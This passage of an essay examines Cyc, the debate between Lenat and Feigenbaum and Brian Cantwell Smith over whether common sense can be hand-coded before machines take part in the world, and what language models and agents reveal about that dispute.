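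That works for a reference tool, but Lenat and Feigenbaum also wanted Cyc to do its own research, and they listed "Nature directly" among the sources it would have to learn from. To do this, Cyc would have to measure things and intervene in them, either with its own instruments or through people acting for it. So their plan already included participation, but only in its last stage, and they disagreed with Smith mainly about whether it could wait that long.

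### Whether the connection can wait

Kirsh gives both sides of this question. In favour of waiting, he argues that concepts explain a great deal even if nobody has explained how they connect with the world. They explain why a person who knows that the pen is on the desk and that the pen is black can infer that the black pen is on the desk, and how someone can use a fact learned in astronomy to make a calendar. They also let us say that two creatures with different bodies have learned the same thing, which would be hard if we described only their movements.

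He even offers an argument for a large knowledge base. We can't be sure that someone means *desk* by "desk", and not *wooden object*, unless they can draw the right inferences in many different situations. The broader their knowledge, the more confident we can be that they understand the word. This is probably the best defence of Cyc against Smith, because it makes understanding depend partly on the kind of broad knowledge Cyc's builders were adding.

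Kirsh's main argument on the other side is that one can't tell whether a set of axioms is adequate for a machine without knowing what the machine can perceive, what it can do and what its goals are. Suppose a chemist writes down the common-sense facts about liquids for a robot. Her basic terms may refer to properties that she can notice only because of long training. Her theory could be correct and still be useless to the robot, which can't detect the differences that the theory relies on. One could later add axioms that connect her terms with the robot's sensors, but Kirsh replies that these would contain substantial knowledge about liquids, so the original theory had left out part of the subject.

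Kirsh also discusses the rule that if you move a block supporting another block, the supported block moves. This seemingly obvious rule fails when the upper block rests on four others, one at each corner, because you can take any one of them away without moving it. Cyc's builders would have added an exception, as they did elsewhere. Kirsh objects that we can't say what the rule means, or which cases count as exceptions, until we know which cases its user would recognise as normal. He thinks that this depends on the user's perception and action. The example is close to the kind of knowledge Cyc contained, so it is more troubling for Lenat and Feigenbaum than an argument about robot hands would be.

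Smith also has a good argument about robot hands. Researchers once thought that to grasp an object, a robot had to compute the object's three-dimensional shape, the final position of every finger joint, and a path from the starting positions to the final ones. But if the hand is *compliant*, meaning that it yields and moulds itself to what it touches, the robot can move its palm to the rough centre of the object and close the hand on contact. It doesn't need the knowledge that seemed necessary, so someone who had started by writing down everything a grasping robot must know would have written down the wrong things.

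Kirsh calls this argument sound but asks how widely it applies. He expects a continuum, from tasks like grasping, which one can't state correctly without considering the body, to abstract ones like arithmetic and word puzzles, where the body hardly matters. Much of what Cyc's staff encoded is nearer the abstract end. It is hard to see, for example, how having hands would change the inference that coke and ore must be worth less than metal. Facts about blocks, liquids and pens are much closer to the grasping end, and consensus reality includes plenty of both kinds of fact.

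Smith therefore needs a fairly strong claim about participation, but he doesn't need to claim that an intelligent system must have a body like ours, or any particular body. A system with a clock, a camera and some way of acting on what it detects might be enough for his purposes. He has to claim that a system's dealings with the world help determine which concepts it has, so that nobody can finish the list of concepts first and connect them to the world afterwards. Claiming only that meaning varies with context isn't enough, because Lenat came to agree with that. Kirsh's examples make the claim about participation plausible for physical common sense, but much less plausible for economics or history.

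This also separates Smith from the roboticist Brooks, who had another paper in the same volume. As Kirsh describes his view, Brooks denied that the world divides neatly into concept-sized pieces, and doubted that any machine could keep an internal model of the world up to date in real time. He wanted to see how far he could get without representation, by building robots from layers of simple control systems and adding new behaviours on top of old ones. He expected most intelligent behaviour to need no concepts at all. Smith wanted a better account of representation. He asked how concepts manage to refer to things, which would be an odd question for someone who thought machines could do without them. If Brooks's robots never got beyond avoiding obstacles, that would count against Brooks's approach but wouldn't weaken Smith's objection to Cyc.

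## What Cyc and language models show about the dispute

Cyc never reached the second stage of the plan, in which it would learn mostly by reading. Lenat and Feigenbaum had forecast that writing the knowledge base by hand would take 200 person-years and $50 million. Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and $200 million, according to the passage of Liu's history that Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*. That is ten times the labour and four times the money they had forecast.

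Large projects often overrun, so the size of the knowledge base matters more here than its cost. Lenat and Feigenbaum counted frames, each of which holds several assertions, so their figures can't be compared directly with counts of assertions. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis 2016) gives 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts for ResearchCyc, a version that Cycorp licensed to researchers. If the full system also has about ten facts per concept, its 30 million assertions would cover about three million concepts. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected fewer than a million to be enough. By 1995, Lenat had reported about a million handwritten axioms. In 1991 he had expected Cyc to learn more readily by reading than from its staff once it held about 10 million facts, and it eventually held three times as many.

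In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that a new company, Lucid, was offering Cyc to banks and hospitals. By then Lenat considered the general knowledge base more or less done. So by their own standard Cyc's builders had written enough, yet Cyc still did not learn by reading. This counts against their theory more than running out of money halfway would have.

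### Cyc's attempts to read

To read a sentence, Cyc had to translate it into CycL, the project's formal language, so that its inference programs could use it. In 2006 Panton and colleagues described a method that parsed English sentences and then checked the candidate translations against the knowledge base. Human reviewers judged about half of the resulting sentences correct. A system that learned on its own with that error rate would soon be reasoning from many false premises. Liu searched Cycorp's publications for English sentences printed with their CycL translations and found only four, all of them easy, such as "Bill Clinton sleeps." But Cycorp published little overall, so the small number is weaker evidence than the 2006 result.

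Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) still described reading as a future goal. It stated that no AI of the time could automatically read and understand unrestricted text, and gave the examples "A was mad at B so he stole his pen" and "A was mad at B because he stole his pen". Readers know at once that the thief is A in the first and B in the second, because they know what makes people angry and what angry people do. Cycorp thought Cyc had exactly the knowledge that other programs lacked for this, and reported that its team was ahead of schedule.

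Two years later, Lenat and Marcus (2023) conceded in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc's command of English was "certainly not as good as ChatGPT or BARD", two chatbots built on language models. Cyc's staff were still checking by hand that every axiom was true by default, general enough and in the right microtheory.

Lenat and Marcus also described asking GPT-3, an early language model, to translate into CycL the question of whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain day in September 2022. The answer looked nearly right to Cyc's team until they read it closely. It represented the date as the thing that touched the object, gave several predicates the wrong names, and included nothing that stood for "you". Even so, Lenat and Marcus thought it might be easier for Cyc to repair this garbled version than to translate the English. They proposed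 having a language model translate the sentences it had trained on, one at a time, while Cyc corrected each translation and checked whether it could already prove or disprove the result.

The proposal is sensible, but it reverses the original plan. Lenat had argued for forty years that a machine needs a large hand-built knowledge base before it can read, and now he hoped that a machine without one would do the reading for Cyc.

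### What Cyc could do

Davis reported that most AI researchers regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure" and that few people outside Cycorp used it. Outsiders instead used Wikipedia or WordNet, a much simpler database of English words. But Davis called for a systematic evaluation, since nobody had published one in over thirty years. He saw several obstacles. Unlike a translation program, Cyc had no particular task on which it could be scored. Its assertions were presumably almost all true, because people had written them, so an evaluator would have to measure how much common sense was missing, and nobody knows how much there is in total. Outsiders could also do little with the system without Cycorp's help, because it was so hard to use.

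He suggested taking a set of everyday inferences and checking whether Cyc has the knowledge each one requires. If it does, can it draw the inference, or is its reasoning too weak or too slow, or does it rank a wrong answer above the right one? If it doesn't, how much work would it take to add what is missing? Copeland had warned that a failure of Cyc might teach people little. The answers to these questions would have been very useful for the present dispute, because without them it is hard to say what failed.

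Cycorp's own account contains some evidence for the breadth hypothesis. The company built a system for the Cleveland Clinic that turned doctors' questions into database queries. A doctor might ask for patients who "had appendectomies in 2016 and 2017". Cyc had a rule that a part removed from an object generally can't be removed again, so it took "and" to mean "or". Under another rule, a blockage in a conduit raises the pressure upstream and lowers it downstream. Cyc had applied this rule to oil pipelines and road traffic before applying it to arteries. Cycorp claimed that over 95 percent of the knowledge its applications used in a typical answer had been in the system for years. If so, general knowledge did carry over to distant fields, as Lenat and Feigenbaum had hoped. However, the company picked these examples, and outsiders could not check the figure. Davis thought the customers must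 have been reasonably satisfied, since they kept paying, but that this meant little unless one knew what they used Cyc for.

Cyc's history gives less support to the hypothesis that knowledge is all there is. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had put off the question of how a program finds the few relevant facts among a million. In a 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus describe how Cyc's team eventually dealt with it. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle apply to any question, but it was so slow that over a million consecutive calls to it ended without an answer. About ten years before the paper, the team quietly switched it off and noticed only that Cyc sometimes ran faster.

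By then Cyc relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. One answered questions like "Is Austin in the Milky Way?" by looking up the answer in a table it had computed in advance, instead of working up from city to state to country to planet. Others solved quadratic equations or balanced chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at some task, the staff showed its chain of reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided all those steps, and often wrote a new program based on the answer.

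Lenat could reasonably say that this was the empirical inquiry hypothesis in practice. The team built a large system, watched it get bogged down, and found out what people do instead. He could also say that a shortcut is a kind of knowledge. But a system in which over a thousand programs compete to work on each step of a problem is a fairly sophisticated control structure, and in 1987 nobody knew that Cyc would need one.

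### What the failure is evidence of

Cyc's failure to learn by reading is roughly what one would expect if Smith was right. People who already understood the world wrote down a great many statements about it, and Cyc never became able to do the same for itself. But one would also expect this failure if Cyc had the right knowledge and reasoned with it too slowly, if secrecy had kept outsiders from finding its faults, or if writing axioms by hand is a bad way to acquire common sense.

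The kinds of text Cyc had trouble with offer one way to choose between these explanations. Kirsh's examples make participation seem important mostly for physical common sense. If a lack of participation was the main problem, Cyc should have been able to read a history book more easily than a repair manual. But it couldn't read ordinary text of any kind without help, even though some of what reading requires, such as working out who stole the pen, doesn't obviously depend on having hands.

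Language models are a better comparison because they also lack bodies, yet they learned to handle sentences like these from text. So the lack of a body can't be what stopped Cyc from reading, at least if reading means what Lenat wanted it for, such as resolving pronouns and answering questions about what a text leaves unsaid. The comparison is more favorable to Smith's complaint about concepts, since language models work without being given an ontology like the one Cyc's staff had to design first.

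### Broad knowledge without hand-coding

A language model learns by predicting text. During training, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to make the word that came next more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks whose results they can score, but no one writes a million axioms for it.

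The result supports much of what Lenat and Feigenbaum said about knowledge. The same model can explain a tax rule, suggest why a circuit is faulty and follow a newspaper story full of metaphors, and it could hardly do this without knowing a great deal about all three. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agreed with Lenat that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, and thought the open questions were how to encode it and how to use it. Knowledge isn't the whole explanation, though, because recent models also do much better on hard problems when they can use more computation to work through them before answering, which is closer to the search that Lenat and Feigenbaum played down.

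The case for hand-coding first has fared much worse. It depended on the claim that a program that knows little must learn slowly because it can't make sense of what it reads. A language model avoids this problem because it doesn't need to understand a sentence to learn something from it. At first it may learn only that "ink" and "pen" often occur together. Later it can use this to predict how a passage about a pen continues, and its prediction errors determine how training adjusts it next. In a way this fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows. But they underestimated how far a learner could get from almost nothing with enough text and computing power. Nobody had enough of either in 1987, so this would have been hard to test.

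Lenat's other reason for hand-coding was that people don't write down what everyone knows. Lenat and Marcus gave the example of whether people believe that cats can breathe. A web search finds millions of pages on related questions but none on this one, because nobody needs to ask it. When they asked ChatGPT whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, it told them something wrong, but models since then have no trouble with such questions. People may never write that cats can breathe, but they write about cats that choke or snore and about vets who give cats oxygen, which makes sense only if cats breathe. Language models can learn from such text much of what Cyc's staff worked out from it by hand.

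The evidence from language models on the explicit knowledge principle is less clear. Most of what they know is in their weights, where nobody can look up a single fact and correct it as one can in Cyc. At best this is what Budding calls tacit knowledge. So a system can have a great deal of usable common sense without storing it as statements, which Lenat and Feigenbaum would not have expected. But models that reason at length write out intermediate steps in words, which they can review and correct. Some of their knowledge is therefore explicit while they work on a problem, even if it is not stored that way.

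Explicit statements also let people trace an answer to its sources, an advantage Lenat stressed to the end of his life. Lenat and Marcus described a physician who asked ChatGPT for a reference and received one to a nonexistent article, attributed to a real journal and to researchers who had published in it. Cyc can list every rule behind a conclusion and where each one came from. Developers have since reduced the problem for language models by letting them search for and cite documents, so that people can again inspect the evidence. This partly supports the principle, but the explicit part is now ordinary prose that nobody has to translate into logic.

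### Whether language models participate

Language models learned from text that people wrote. Smith's case now depends partly on whether this gives the models any part in the world that the text describes.

There is a reasonable argument that it does. People wrote about bottles because they had handled bottles, so a causal chain runs from the bottles to the model's weights. We accept such chains for people. No living historian has met Napoleon, but historians can think about him because other people's reports connect them with him. On this view, a language model is connected to bottles in the same way, though by a slightly longer chain.

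But a historian who joins the chain can already perceive and act. She has met other people, and if a letter from Napoleon looks suspicious, she can go to the archive and examine the paper. During its training on text, a model can compare a sentence only with other sentences. Many current models also train on images and sound, so they can compare sentences with more than text, but they still don't act on any of it. So this first stage of training seems closer to having a great many descriptions than to taking part in anything.

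Agents are a harder case. A language model works as an agent when developers let it run other programs and receive the results. It can check the time, find out that the library closes in twenty minutes, and reserve the book. It can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Earlier it seemed that a clock, a camera and some way of acting might be enough for Smith, and an agent can have all three. Cyc had some of these abilities too. Cycorp preferred to have it look up stock prices and weather data at their source, and built a system that monitored an oil company's production and alerted the engineers.

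A defender of Smith can reply that the model gets most of its concepts from text and developers connect it to the world afterwards, which is the separation Smith rejected. This was a good reply to the earliest agents, whose weights did not change with the results of their actions. It is weaker now that developers also train models by letting them attempt tasks and adjusting the weights according to the results. The results of a model's actions can then change how it represents the things it acts on.

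How much this matters probably depends on the subject. An agent trained by writing and fixing programs knows bugs directly, because it has caused them, found them and seen what happens when they are gone, but it knows about milk only second-hand. If Smith was right that participation shapes concepts, such an agent should have a firmer grasp of software than of pouring milk. Lenat and Marcus made a small concession, writing that some applications would be almost impossible without senses or movement, though many need neither. They also doubted that even English could express how to use a can opener.

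### Smith's later view

Smith returned to the subject in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which opens with the claim that neither deep learning nor any proposed successor "will lead to genuine intelligence". Deep learning is the method behind language models. Smith distinguished *reckoning* from *judgement*. Reckoning is the kind of calculation at which computers excel, and in *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme, he counted both hand-coded AI and deep learning as examples of it. Judgement requires a system to hold its concepts answerable to the world and to have some sense of what is at stake in its actions. To describe what computers lack, Smith borrowed the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase that they "don't give a damn".

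According to Hauser's review of the book, Smith thought systems of Cyc's generation went wrong because their designers assumed that the world comes already divided into distinct objects with clear properties. Smith used the word *registration* for taking the world to consist of particular things, and he thought these programs only registered what people had already registered for them. Such a program might recommend treating an infected kidney by putting it in boiling water. Its builders could add a rule against this, but the program would still have no contact with the world, where boiling water kills the patient as well as the infection.

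Smith had a higher opinion of deep learning, because it starts from large amounts of low-level data, needs no ready-made list of objects, and can respond to differences for which nobody has a concept. He thought that much of this was lost when people reduced the output to a label or a credit score. He was also sceptical of attempts to make such systems explain themselves, since the explanations would have to use the same crude categories that caused this loss. Lenat, by contrast, wanted AI systems to explain themselves. The list of requirements for trustworthy AI that he and Marcus drew up begins with an explanation of every answer, down to its sources.

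In his 2019 book, Smith requires more of a machine than he did in 1991. Kirsh describes the earlier argument as being about how concepts refer to things and how they depend on perceiving and acting. A machine could in principle meet those conditions by having the right connections to its surroundings. In the book, Smith also requires the machine to care whether it gets things right. He developed the idea of registration after the exchange with Lenat and Feigenbaum too, mainly in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996).

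This makes his position harder to refute by building an impressive machine, but also harder to test. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file, notices, restores it and warns the owner. If judgement consists in reliably behaving like this, developers can train agents to do it and measure how often they succeed. If judgement requires something more, McCarthy's request applies again, and someone should describe the simplest problem that a system can't solve without it. Smith could answer that he was writing about what a system is, not only what it can do. But Lenat and Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to find adequate solutions quickly, so they could have accepted that answer without giving up any of their claims.

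Hauser raises two further difficulties. First, people often lack judgement in Smith's sense, as racists do, so putting a person in charge of a reckoning system doesn't guarantee judgement. Second, algorithms now create some of the facts that a person with judgement would defer to. A bank employee who doubts a customer's credit score can look into the customer's actual circumstances, but these will include the loans that other banks refused because of the score.
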